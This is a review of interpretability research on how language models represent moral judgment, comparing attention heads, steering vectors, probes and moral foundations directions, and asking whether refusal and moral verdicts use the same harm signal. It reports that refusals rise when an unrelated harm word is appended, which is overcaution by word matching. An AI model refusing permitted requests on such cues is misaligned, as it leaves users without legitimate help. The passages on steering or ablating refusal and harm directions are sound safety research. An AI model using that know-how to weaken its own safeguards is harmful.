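### Crying children, tents and harvests

They wrote pairs of short phrases in which changing one to three tokens makes one version better than the other. In moral pairs, one version is morally better. In norm pairs, it is better by another standard for conduct or work, namely prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. In descriptive pairs, one version describes a better thing or situation, and nobody's conduct is involved.

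| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Norm | 107 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

Five people rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing which kind each was meant to be. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four raters confirmed both which version was better and which kind of pair it was. The raters also scored how much the difference between the versions was a moral one, from 0 to 3, and the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the norm pairs 0.2. The norm pairs are the most important control, because most earlier studies called a component moral after comparing moral text only with immoral or neutral text.

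Each phrase appeared in two main prompts. Both open with a sentence that calls a sunny day good and another that calls a flat tyre bad, followed by the phrase. One prompt then ends with "is morally" and the other with "is". The model's score is the total probability it gives to 14 words such as "acceptable" and "good", minus the total for 14 words such as "wrong" and "bad". The gap is the score for the better version minus the score for the worse one, and it measures how strongly the model prefers the better version.

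The results come from the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The tuned versions received plain text without their chat format, so the results describe how they complete a sentence and may not hold for their answers to users.

### A head's share of the effect

The study concentrates on ten attention heads in each model. The researchers chose these heads because, on 73 other moral pairs that all ended in "is morally", copying the heads' output from the better version into the worse one changed the answer much more than it did for neutral pairs. Taken alone, that result suggests the heads are specific to moral judgment.

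But almost every head looks moral by that standard. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones. Liga and colleagues therefore measure how a pair's total effect divides among the heads. If e is the change in score from copying one head's output, then

share of head h = |e of h| / sum of |e| over all heads.

Suppose a model has four heads. On the crying-child pair, copying their outputs changes the score by 0.30, 0.10, −0.05 and 0.05. The absolute values add up to 0.50, so the first head's share is 0.60. On the tent pair, the changes are 0.12, 0.04, −0.02 and 0.02, which add up to 0.20, and the first head's share is again 0.60. Its raw effect is two and a half times as large on the moral pair, but so is every other head's, and the ratio of its two shares is 1. (A share of 0.60 doesn't mean that the head produces 60% of the verdict,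 because heads interact and the formula ignores which way each one pushes.)

The possible explanations predict different shares. If the ten heads respond to moral content, their share should be larger on moral pairs than on norm pairs, with or without the word "morally". If they respond to the word, their share should be little larger than that of random heads when the word is removed. If they support judgment by any norm, their shares on moral and norm pairs should be about equal in both prompts.

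Averaged over the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals fall within 0.8 to 1.25, the range the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as no meaningful difference. The ten heads don't depend on the word, since without it they still carried four to five times the share of ten random heads. The results were similar when the researchers chose ten new heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half (ratios of 1.04 and 0.99), so a poor choice of heads in the original search doesn't explain them.

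The models also rely on these heads. With "morally" in the prompt, replacing the ten heads' output with its average reduced the gap by a median of 23% on moral pairs, 28% on norm pairs and 25% on descriptive pairs, while doing the same to random sets of ten heads reduced it by about 1%. Most of each preference remained, so the ten heads are only part of the mechanism.

The heads also affect verdicts on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a separate collection of everyday conduct that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Removing the heads cut the difference between the two groups' average scores by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, while removing random heads cut it by 1% to 3%. The ranking changed much less. With the prompt ending in "morally", the chance that an acceptable scenario outscored an unacceptable one fell only from 0.90 to 0.86. Removing the heads therefore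 weakens the verdicts more than it makes them wrong. Because every scenario calls for a moral judgment, the test can't show whether the heads are specific to morality.

The result extends less clearly to decisions. When models chose between the two versions of a phrase by answering "A" or "B", removing the heads cut the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24%, but this exceeded the loss from every random set in only 6 of the 14 models. The heads matter most reliably when the answer is a word like "good" or "wrong". A model that says which of two acts it would choose may rely on other heads.

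### Losing a raffle

The ten heads carried about a fifth more of the effect on norm pairs than on descriptive pairs. This might be because they respond especially to conduct, or because the pairs differ in form and subject. The descriptive pairs are all noun phrases about things, such as the harvest, while the other pairs begin with a verb and involve a person. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is at issue, such as "Winning / losing the raffle at the village fair" and "Getting through the winter without / with a cold". They used 58 of these, in the same sentence patterns as the moral and norm pairs.

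The table gives the ten heads' share as a multiple of the share of ten random heads.

| Kind of pair | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.44 | 4.36 |
| Norm | 5.47 | 4.86 |
| Good or bad luck for a person | 4.97 | 4.88 |
| Descriptive, about a thing | 4.59 | 4.01 |

Without the word "morally", luck engaged the heads as much as conduct did, even though nobody deserves blame for bad luck such as losing a raffle. The ratio of the share on norm pairs to the share on luck pairs was 1.00 (95% interval 0.92 to 1.09), and the figure for moral pairs was, if anything, lower. In these models, the heads that help produce the verdict "wrong" when Mara poisons Tom would probably also help produce "bad" when Tom is poisoned by accident.

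We would expect this result from a model that only weighs outcomes, but it doesn't show that these models do so. One model might estimate how much harm a phrase describes, while another might work out what Mara did, knew and wanted before judging how bad it was. If both passed the resulting degree of badness through the same ten heads, both would show a ratio of 1.00 between misconduct and misfortune. The result is strong evidence that these heads don't specialise in evaluating acts, but it doesn't show what the earlier layers compute and send to them.

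Tracing the signals that reach the heads showed that they came in similar proportions from the changed words, the rest of the phrase and the end of the prompt, for moral and norm pairs alike. But almost all of those pairs involve conduct, so this comparison can't show whether signals about misfortune take the same route. A closer test would hold the harm fixed and vary only the conduct, as in "Tripping a stranger deliberately" and "Tripping a stranger accidentally". If copying an early hidden state from one phrase to the other changed both the heads' output and the verdict, information about the conduct would be reaching the heads.

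The luck pairs also have weaker support than the main pairs, because the researchers added them after the main analysis and had three language models check the labels instead of the five annotators. The luck pairs have the same grammar as the conduct pairs, so the larger share on luck than on things (a ratio of 1.22 without "morally") could come from the presence of a verb as easily as from that of a person.

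With "morally" in the prompt, luck was about halfway between norm pairs and things, and the ratio of norm to luck rose to 1.11 (1.04 to 1.19). Asking for a moral verdict may make the heads slightly more sensitive to conduct. Or the models may simply treat prompts like "Losing the raffle at the village fair is morally" differently because they are odd to complete.

### One direction for approval

Liga and colleagues also found a single direction that changes every kind of verdict. They computed a difference-of-means vector from the better and worse versions of half the norm pairs. They then tested it on phrases not used to compute it, adding it to the last token's hidden state three quarters of the way through each model. In all 14 models, this raised the scores of moral, norm and descriptive phrases by between 40% and 240% of the usual gap.

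This vector was made without any moral pairs, yet it makes a model more approving of mocking a child. Directions made from moral pairs alone and from norm pairs alone are also similar, with cosines between 0.72 and 0.94. The vector raises the scores of both the better and worse versions, so it pushes the model toward approval in general and doesn't help it tell good conduct from bad.

Any steering vector that contains some of this approval direction will change moral verdicts, whatever its name. This may partly explain why the intention and obligation vectors made models' answers about blame harsher, and it could also affect vectors named after ethical theories. Researchers could check by making an approval direction from non-moral judgments, such as those about tents and table manners, subtracting it from their moral vector and measuring how much of the effect remains.

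### Features that detect a word

Much of the work on moral concepts looks for them with a sparse autoencoder, a network separate from the language model that learns to rebuild a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. These vectors are called features, and researchers hope that each one stands for a recognisable pattern in the text. Liga and colleagues used 14 such dictionaries, made for seven of the models. In each dictionary, an initial search found between 37 and 222 features that changed more between the two versions of a moral pair than between those of a neutral pair.

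Most of these features turned out to detect the word "morally". In one dictionary for Llama-3.2-1B, the 91 selected features had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts, which ended in "morally", and 0.001 on neutral prompts, most of which ended in "typically". Swapping the endings raised activation to 0.096 on the neutral prompts and lowered it to 0.007 on the moral ones.

The new pairs gave the same result in all 14 dictionaries. When the prompt ended in "is morally", descriptive phrases, such as one about a good harvest, activated the selected features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. The features responded at about half strength when the last word was "socially", and hardly at all when the prompt opened with "Morally speaking" and ended in "is". The features therefore depend on the word at the position where the researchers read them.

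This is close to text matching, and a study without the swapped endings could have mistaken these features for moral ones. The result is weaker evidence about the models themselves, because the dictionaries capture little of what changes between the two versions of a pair. A feature for moral content could exist in a part of the hidden state that the dictionaries don't describe.

### The models do know which matters are moral

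All 14 models, including those with 1 billion parameters, can tell a moral failing from a practical one despite the shared heads. After five worked examples, each model completed prompts such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is a matter of". Out of five standards, the one to which the model gave the highest probability was correct for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing.

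The hidden states also contain this information when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a hidden state makes likely by replacing the remaining layers with a linear approximation. At the best layer, the estimated probability of words such as "morality" was higher for a randomly chosen moral phrase than for a randomly chosen norm phrase 95% to 99% of the time.

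To test whether the information affects the verdict, the researchers removed the direction that the lens associates with moral words, or swapped it for the direction of another standard. In seven of the eight models, this cut the gap on moral pairs by 2% to 11% and cut the gaps on other pairs by less or not at all. They derived the direction from the category words, not the test phrases, so they can't have accidentally fitted it to those phrases.

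In terms of the five findings set out at the start, this result goes beyond decoding, because removing the information changes moral verdicts more than other verdicts. But at least 89% of the moral gap remains, so in these models a moral verdict depends only slightly on the removed information that the matter is moral. Other copies of that information could survive elsewhere in the hidden state.

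Such effects may concern morality itself or just the topics that moral phrases tend to cover, and it is hard to know which. To separate the two, Liga and colleagues wrote closely matched phrases, such as driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" and "your own seatbelt". The act and nearly all the words are the same, but the first is mainly a moral matter and the second a prudential one. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral version 90% of the time, so the information isn't just about topic.

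By contrast, some neurons that had seemed specific to morality failed this test. Removing them cut the gap on moral pairs by 5% to 9% in four Llama models and barely changed it on norm pairs. On the twins, however, removing them weakened the moral and prudential verdicts about equally. These neurons seem to respond to the kind of situation, such as a car journey without a seatbelt, regardless of who is at risk.

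The models' own verdicts did differ between the twins. The preference for the better version was clearly stronger for the moral twin in 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, and clearly stronger for the prudential twin in none. So the models often weigh a harm to others more heavily than the same harm to oneself. That could reflect an evaluation of the act, because risking someone else's life is a different act from risking one's own. But in the seatbelt example, a model that weighed only outcomes would show the same difference if it counted a child's death as worse than an adult's.

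### Separate kinds of moral concern

Even if moral and non-moral judgments share the mechanism that finally produces "good" or "bad", models might still have specifically moral structure earlier in their computation. Moral foundations theory in social psychology sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for each of these in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

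The dataset has about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each moral foundation and about 200 more that break a social convention. Each direction is the difference of means between a foundation's scenarios and the convention scenarios. This is a better contrast than neutral text because it should cancel much of what all disapproved conduct has in common. The scenarios also have similar lengths, and the moral ones did not generally score as more negative on a simple measure of sentiment. These checks don't cover seriousness, though, and a betrayal is usually worse than a breach of etiquette, so the directions may partly measure how serious the conduct is.

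The group then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the seven base models, the directions separated the labelled posts from a comparison set at the best layer for all 35 combinations of model and foundation. This suggests that models learn the distinctions from ordinary text, before any instruction tuning.

But the separation is modest. In the base model that did best, a labelled post scored above a comparison post about 66% of the time (chance is 50%), averaged over the five foundations. For loyalty, the median across base models was 56%. The researchers also picked each layer for its separation on these same posts. These figures don't support the paper's description of the foundations as "highly separable".

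The directions also barely distinguished loyalty from authority in any of the 14 models. Sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12, although the theory usually groups it with care. These results are reasonable evidence that models represent more than one kind of moral concern, but they don't support five separate ones.

Yu and colleagues steered the models by adding each foundation's direction, then measured their answers to a standard questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose or fell in proportion to the steering strength. At these strengths, accuracy on general exam questions dropped by at most 2.25 points in the 11 models tested.

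The steering test has no control using random vectors of the same length, and it reports only the matching foundation's score for each direction. The answers are ratings from 1 to 5, so a vector that raised every rating would raise all five foundation scores and look like five successes. The researchers also picked the layer with the steepest response on the same questionnaire, which favours a positive result.

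A second experiment partly makes up for this. The researchers steered from authority toward care and measured six scores from a questionnaire about personal values, after correcting for any general tendency to give high ratings. Theory predicts that three of the scores should rise and three should fall. The scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases, compared with about 42 expected by chance. The scores overlap, so the 84 cases aren't independent, but a general rise in ratings couldn't produce this pattern.

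### What the moral directions have in common

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used three small or mid-sized base models to study how such directions relate to one another. The study trained six probes, one for each of the five foundations and one for liberty, to distinguish moral sentences from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. The cosines between the probes' directions would be close to 1 if all six had learned to detect moral content in general, and close to 0 if the foundations had nothing in common.

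The six moral directions had an average pairwise cosine of 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Probes for a set of non-moral concepts, prepared in the same way, averaged only 0.013. If each moral direction consists of a part that all six share and a part of its own, perpendicular to everything else, then the cosine between any two unit-length directions is the squared length of the shared part. A cosine of 0.26 would then mean that the shared part accounts for about a quarter of each direction's squared length.

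The non-moral concepts rule out the explanation that any probe trained against neutral text finds the same general difference, but they don't rule out emotion. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than their neutral counterparts, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the part the moral directions share could be emotional charge rather than moral content. The raffle result makes this a serious possibility, since good and bad luck engaged the ten heads as much as conduct did. Probes for bereavement, illness and winning the lottery could test this. If their directions also contained the shared part, that part wouldn't be specifically moral.

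In the smallest model, each probe also learned 2,049 weights from 64 sentences, so its direction could be noisy. The study retrained the probes on resampled sentences to measure how much the direction varied. It tested robustness by adding noise to the hidden states that the probes read. This test shows how well the information survives noise, but not whether a verdict depends on that information.

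The same study trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, each setting two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would take hours. Each dilemma's direction lay mostly outside the plane of its two foundations' directions, though the part inside was 2.7 times as large as for mismatched foundations. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent the conflict itself and not a judgment that has already resolved it. That is plausible, but the probes only had to separate dilemmas from neutral sentences, so the part outside the plane could also reflect other content that dilemmas share.

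### When moral value leaks into grammar

If models mix up different kinds of good and bad, one kind should distort their ratings of another. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with 17 acts, from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medicine. They described each act with four levels of grammatical error, so morality and grammar varied independently. People's moral ratings were almost unrelated to their grammatical ratings, with a correlation of just 0.05.

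The correlation was much higher in several open models, at 0.46 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.39 in Qwen2.5-72B and 0.40 in Gemma-3-27B. On a scale from −10 to 10 for grammar, Qwen2.5-7B gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. Large closed models did not show this effect on grammar ratings.

The morality of the act also affected ratings of price. The researchers added an irrelevant object to each sentence, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked how valuable the object was. Ratings from GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, correlated at about 0.6 with the object's actual price and at 0.46 with the morality of the act.

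The morality of the acts affected the models' grammar ratings, but not the reverse. Gemma-3-27B's moral ratings correlated at 0.98 with people's moral ratings and at only 0.06 with people's grammar ratings. If a model had a single undifferentiated sense of "good", bad grammar should lower its moral ratings as well, so these models do keep some distinction. Another possibility is that the acts are so extreme that their effect on the ratings hides the effect of a wrong verb ending.

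To test for a causal link, Cho and colleagues made a morality vector from very good and very bad acts and intervened on it while the models rated grammar and price. Ordinary ablation, which removes the component along the vector, didn't work reliably, so they subtracted the component twice, which reverses it. With the vector (1, 0), a hidden state of (3, 1) becomes (−3, 1) instead of (0, 1). In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Intervening in the middle layers also brought grammar ratings closer to people's.

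Reversing the vector repaired the ratings, but the paper describes this as removing moral information, which is a different operation. Suppose a grammar rating equals true grammar plus 0.4 times morality. If all of the moral influence passed through the vector, reversing it would give true grammar minus 0.4 times morality, which is just as distorted. If only half of the influence passed through the vector, the reversed half would cancel the other half and leave true grammar. The improvement suggests that the vector carries only part of the influence and that reversing it happens to offset the rest.

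This study controls well for several other explanations. The human ratings show that the correlation isn't built into the sentences. It also persists when the model assigns equal probability to the sentences at each level of grammar, so it isn't just a reaction to unusual text. The intervention had no consistent effect on ratings of animal size, temperature or wetness.

None of these controls separates moral value from good and bad in general. The acts used to make the morality vector, which include smuggling clean water into a besieged town and setting off a nuclear device, differ in how much suffering they cause or relieve as well as in how right they are. Animal size doesn't help as a control because neither large nor small is good or bad. A vector made from winning and losing raffles would help, because those outcomes are good or bad without being right or wrong. If reversing it improved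 the ratings of grammar and price as much as reversing the morality vector does, those ratings would be affected by good and bad in general, and it would be wrong to call the effect moral.

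## Does a moral verdict read the same harm signal as a refusal?

A chat model that calls poisoning wrong will usually also refuse to explain how to poison someone. Both responses seem to require recognising harm, so they could use the same internal representation of it. If they do, the large body of research on refusals would also help explain moral verdicts. But if refusals depend on something cruder, such as alarming words, we could learn little from them about whether a model evaluates acts.

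### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for how harmful a request is and another for whether the model will refuse it. To show that the two differ, they gave models harmless instructions and had them answer "Certainly" or "No" to the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" Steering along the harmfulness direction could change the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". *HARC* (2026) reports both directions in five model families.

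That contrast is weaker than it looks, because "No" is both the correct answer and a typical word of refusal. The forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* explains that the task was meant to give the two directions opposite effects. But a refusal direction that only promoted words like "No" would pass this test regardless of its effect on the model's representation of harm. Asking "Is this prompt safe?" would reveal such a direction, since "No" would then mean that the prompt is harmful.

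The harmfulness direction has also failed a stricter control. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a harm direction and along 20 random directions of the same length. Steering along the harm direction pushed the model toward "safe" but changed none of its 100 answers. The most disruptive random directions changed more than 60%. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, harm steering changed 33% of answers, but nobody has repeated that test with random directions.

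Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, computed directions for 11 categories of harm and subtracted what each shared with a general harm direction. They then steered harmless requests along the remainders. The categories that most increased judgments of harm also tended to produce the most refusals (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94), but there were exceptions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate and harassment raised the share of requests that the model classed as potentially harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1% of requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised that share by only 5.1 points, but the model refused 7.1%. Neither the harm-judgment test nor the refusal test had a random-vector control.

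Refusals can also increase when the request stays the same. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added an unrelated harm word to the end of 130 prompts that eight models had answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model, so refusal is partly text matching.

### Four representations in one model

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) directly compares refusal with moral judgment. The main experiments use OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developer also released checkpoints from earlier in training. All four representations are computed as differences of means at layer 16 of 32.

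| Representation | Hidden states compared | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Moral subspace | Moral and neutral texts | Averaged over the text |
| Harm direction | Harmful and harmless versions of a request | End of the request |
| Refusal direction | Requests the model refuses and requests it answers | Just before the answer |
| Judgment direction | Cases where the model approves and cases where it disapproves | Just before the answer |

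The moral subspace has three dimensions and combines one direction each from a collection of stories about everyday conduct, a collection of fables and the ETHICS scenarios. In one contrasting pair, Dan stops his car to help a cyclist who has fallen, while in the neutral version he slows down behind her and waits for the light to change. The subspace therefore represents whether moral content is present rather than whether the conduct is good or bad.

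### Why 0.10 is a small cosine

The refusal and judgment directions have a cosine of 0.10 in OLMo-3. That is about eight times the 0.012 expected of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so it might look like evidence of a link. But just before the answer, the model's hidden states vary along far fewer dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson estimates how many with the participation ratio,

PR = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²),

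where each λ is the variance along one principal axis. Four axes with equal variance give a ratio of 4, and a single axis with nearly all the variance gives a ratio close to 1. At this token, the ratio in OLMo-3 is 14.7, and unrelated directions in about 15 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.2.

The study therefore compares its results with a matched null, the range of cosines produced by random directions that vary in the same way as the model's hidden states. In OLMo-3, 95% of these cosines fall below 0.41. The cosine between the refusal and judgment directions is also below the corresponding limit in Llama-3.1-8B (0.08 against 0.51) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.32 against 0.42), although the Qwen result is less secure. These low cosines are what one would expect if the two directions were unrelated, though Reblitz-Richardson interprets them as active separation.

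Matched nulls can also show when a test has no power. At the token just before OLMo-3's answer, directions known to be moral have only 0.40 to 0.47 of their length inside the subspace formed by the other moral directions, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low value for refusal at this token would therefore not show that refusal is unrelated to moral content.

Cosine similarity between the refusal and moral judgment directions compares only the two decisions, even when the measurement is reliable. The directions could be unrelated while both decisions still depend on the same harm signal earlier in the model, so testing for a common input requires an intervention.

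### Copying wider slices of moral content

Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of matched requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and another for help managing the employer's money honestly. The experiment copies the difference between the two hidden states from one run into the other, then measures how far the state just before the answer moves along the refusal and judgment directions. Next, it copies only the part of the difference that lies in k moral directions. The fraction transferred is

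R(k) = shift from copying k directions / shift from copying the whole difference.

Suppose the two hidden states differ by (2, 1, 3), and only the first two numbers belong to the moral subspace. Refusal depends on the first number plus twice the third, while judgment depends on the first plus twice the second. Copying all three numbers shifts refusal by 8 and judgment by 4. Copying only the first shifts each by 2, so R is 0.25 for refusal and 0.5 for judgment. Copying the second as well leaves R at 0.25 for refusal but raises it to 1 for judgment.

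The real experiment needed up to 16 directions, so it used a larger moral subspace than the three-dimensional one. The directions in this larger subspace are those along which the differences between moral and neutral texts vary most.

| Moral directions copied | R for refusal | R for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Copying the harm direction alone transferred 0.33 of the refusal effect, and random directions transferred almost nothing. The effect on refusal therefore levels off at about what a single harm direction achieves, while the effect on judgment keeps growing as the subspace widens. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on perceived harm and only slightly on the other moral content that affects judgment.

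### How strong is the contrast?

The refusal figures come from 42 pairs, of which 19 were a replication. Both runs share one set of judgment measurements, so the replication did not retest the judgment curve. The study gives no confidence interval for the gap between the curves. In a related comparison using the three-dimensional subspace, the difference was 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling it would take about 140 pairs.

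Refusal may depend on more than the harm direction, even though the effect on refusal levelled off near that direction's effect. Copying the three-dimensional subspace with the harm direction removed still moved refusal about half as far as copying the full subspace, though this remaining effect was close to the limit of what the experiment could detect.

It is also unclear what the additional directions represent. The first direction captures 97% of the average difference between moral and neutral texts, but copying it barely affects judgment. Nearly all of the effect comes from the other 15, which raise that figure to only 99%. They might represent finer moral distinctions, or just the topics on which the texts differ. A 16-dimensional subspace made from non-moral contrasts, such as cheerful and gloomy texts, would be a better control than random directions.

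The study reports how the harm direction affects refusal but not how it affects moral judgment, which is the most important missing measurement. Moral judgment in OLMo-3 might use the same harm signal along with other information, or it might largely bypass that signal.

The outcomes are also measured as positions along directions inside the model, not as the verdicts it writes. The judgment direction contrasts approval with disapproval, so it may partly be the general direction for good and bad that also affects judgments of tents and harvests.

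A separate experiment suggests that moral verdicts and refusals are not fully independent. Removing the judgment direction from OLMo-3's hidden states raised its refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 62% to 74%, while removing random directions changed no decisions. The result doesn't establish whether moral judgment normally influences refusal, because the judgment direction might also contain part of the refusal signal.

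### Llama and Qwen

That contrast doesn't appear in Llama-3.1-8B, where refusal seems to depend on much of the same moral content as judgment. At layer 12, moral directions transferred 0.85 of the refusal effect and 0.79 of the judgment effect. The harm direction alone transferred 0.59 of the refusal effect.

An intervention on Llama's refusal direction supports this. It lowered the model's accuracy on 48 moral choices from 75% to 60%, while intervening on random directions of the same length left it near 75%. In OLMo-3, a similar intervention did not reduce accuracy.

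The choice of layer affects the comparison. By layer 16, copying content from a harmless request no longer consistently shifts Llama's refusal, which suggests that the refusal is already determined by then. Reblitz-Richardson therefore compares both models at layer 12. There, OLMo-3's figures are 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a gap of 0.10, compared with 0.42 at layer 16. The models still differ, but the difference is much smaller than in the main result.

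It is unresolved whether moral verdicts and refusals use the same harm signal in Qwen2.5-7B. Moral directions transferred 0.54 of the model's refusal effect, compared with 0.38 for harm alone. The gap between judgment and refusal was 0.12 over 19 pairs, with an interval that includes zero (−0.04 to 0.25). For GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence is only correlational. During the model's written reasoning, its refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with moral content unrelated to harm.

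### Moral content forms before refusal

Refusal and judgment may rely on different information because they arise at different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson followed the moral subspace through 25 checkpoints of OLMo-3. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, the subspace already had a cosine of 0.869 with its fully pretrained version. The cosine reached 0.999 by the end, though it had to approach 1 as training neared the endpoint used for comparison. Reblitz-Richardson also found that in the smaller OLMo-2 1B, the overlap between directions for different moral foundations appears early, well before the probes stop improving.

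Fine-tuning on example answers then rotated OLMo-3's moral subspace by about 40 degrees (a cosine of 0.757 with the base version). Later training on preferences and rewards left it almost unchanged. Reblitz-Richardson describes this as reorienting moral knowledge without rebuilding it. Probes for moral content stayed at 100% accuracy throughout, which is consistent with that description, but these probes only distinguish moral from neutral text. The rotation also leaves 43% of the squared length outside the original direction, so tuning could have changed some of the content as well as its orientation.

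The refusal direction, by contrast, seems to come mostly from tuning. Its cosine with the base model's direction for the same kinds of request is only 0.155, though that is about twice the 0.070 limit of the matched null. The cosine barely changed over 13 late checkpoints of pretraining.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found a similar order in 18 pairs of base and tuned models. Probes could already distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the base models, and tuning didn't systematically improve the probes' performance. But in all 18 pairs, tuning made the feed-forward blocks raise the scores of refusal words more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In the main comparison, only the tuned models received a chat format, but the increase persisted in all six pairs tested on identical input.

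Refusal is therefore a poor guide to how a model represents right and wrong. A base model may represent harm without refusing anything, and tuning may connect refusal to only part of that representation.

### Harm without an agent

Evaluating Mara's conduct, whether by the act or by the outcome, requires detecting that Tom was harmed. But a signal for how severe the harm is can't explain a harsher verdict for poisoning him than for withholding the antidote, because it doesn't identify who caused his death or how.

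The harm directions in these studies are especially unlikely to identify the agent because they come from requests, where the potential wrongdoer is nearly always the user. The requests differ in whether the task is dangerous or safe, so a direction could separate them perfectly without containing any information about who did what.

Some representations do depend on who is harmed. In *The Pain Axis*, the pain direction responded more strongly to insults aimed at the model than to nearly identical insults that users aimed at themselves. When the assistant insulted the user instead, the direction responded just as strongly just before the user's reply. It may therefore track harm to whoever speaks next. But the insults always came from the other speaker, so the result doesn't show that the direction identifies a wrongdoer.

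Researchers could test whether OLMo-3's other moral directions carry information about the agent by using the version of the poisoning in which Joan stirs in the poison and Mara sits by. The harm signal should be nearly the same as when Mara stirs it in. If copying the activations along the other moral directions from Mara's poisoning into Joan's made the verdict on Mara harsher, those directions would be carrying information about what she did.

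## Is judging by rules represented separately from judging by consequences?

A model could condemn Mara because poisoning people breaks a rule, or because Tom died. The first reason fits act-based evaluation and the second fits outcome-based evaluation. If a model represented the two kinds of reason separately, researchers could find out which one its verdict depends on. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) reports a separate direction for this distinction in three models. But the experiment varied the question the models received, so the direction may distinguish two kinds of question rather than two ways of judging.

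### Crossing the question with the answer

The scenarios come from ETHICS and two similar collections about everyday conduct, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101. Shi combined them with two kinds of question. A rule question names a norm, such as being careful around unfamiliar animals, and asks whether the action is acceptable given that norm. A consequence question usually reads "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved, is this action acceptable?" According to the collections' labels, the right answer is "acceptable" for half the questions of each kind.

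Each of the four combinations of question type and answer has 180 training examples and 60 test examples. The balance is important because rules mostly forbid things. If most rule questions had the answer "unacceptable", a probe meant to detect rule questions could succeed by detecting disapproval.

Shi used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. At each layer, Shi trained two probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, one to distinguish rule questions from consequence questions and the other to predict whether the right answer was "acceptable". The probes' weights, scaled to length 1, serve as a style direction and an answer direction. An example's score on each direction is how far its hidden state lies along that direction. The table gives the correlations between these scores and the two labels at each model's best layer.

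| Model | Layer | Style score with question | Style score with answer | Answer score with answer | Style score with answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 of 28 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 32 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 32 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.91 | −0.02 |

Each direction varies little with the other factor, so the two can't be a single scale of moral strictness. Question and answer are uncorrelated in the dataset, so the squares of any one direction's correlations with them can sum to at most 1. In Qwen, 0.90² + 0.86² is about 1.5, so one direction could not have produced both results.

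The two kinds of question are easy to tell apart, however, because they use different words. A classifier that received only word counts also separated them perfectly on the test set. The near-zero correlations are also largely a result of the design. When the training examples are balanced, the answer doesn't help a probe predict which kind of question was asked. And if each score follows its own label closely, and the labels are uncorrelated, the scores will be nearly uncorrelated too. Uncorrelated scores don't require perpendicular directions, although Shi calls the directions orthogonal on this basis.

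### Pushing along the style direction

Shi next steered Qwen at layer 10 by adding or subtracting 60 times the style direction, a vector about 14% as long as the hidden state. The verdict is a logit difference, and positive values favor "acceptable". The table shows how far the verdict moved in the main experiment and in a separate comparison of layers, which used +60 throughout.

| Question | Right answer | Main dose | Main shift | Shift at +60 in the layer comparison |
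|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Acceptable | +60 | +2.03 | −1.08 |
| Rule | Unacceptable | +60 | +2.88 | −0.08 |
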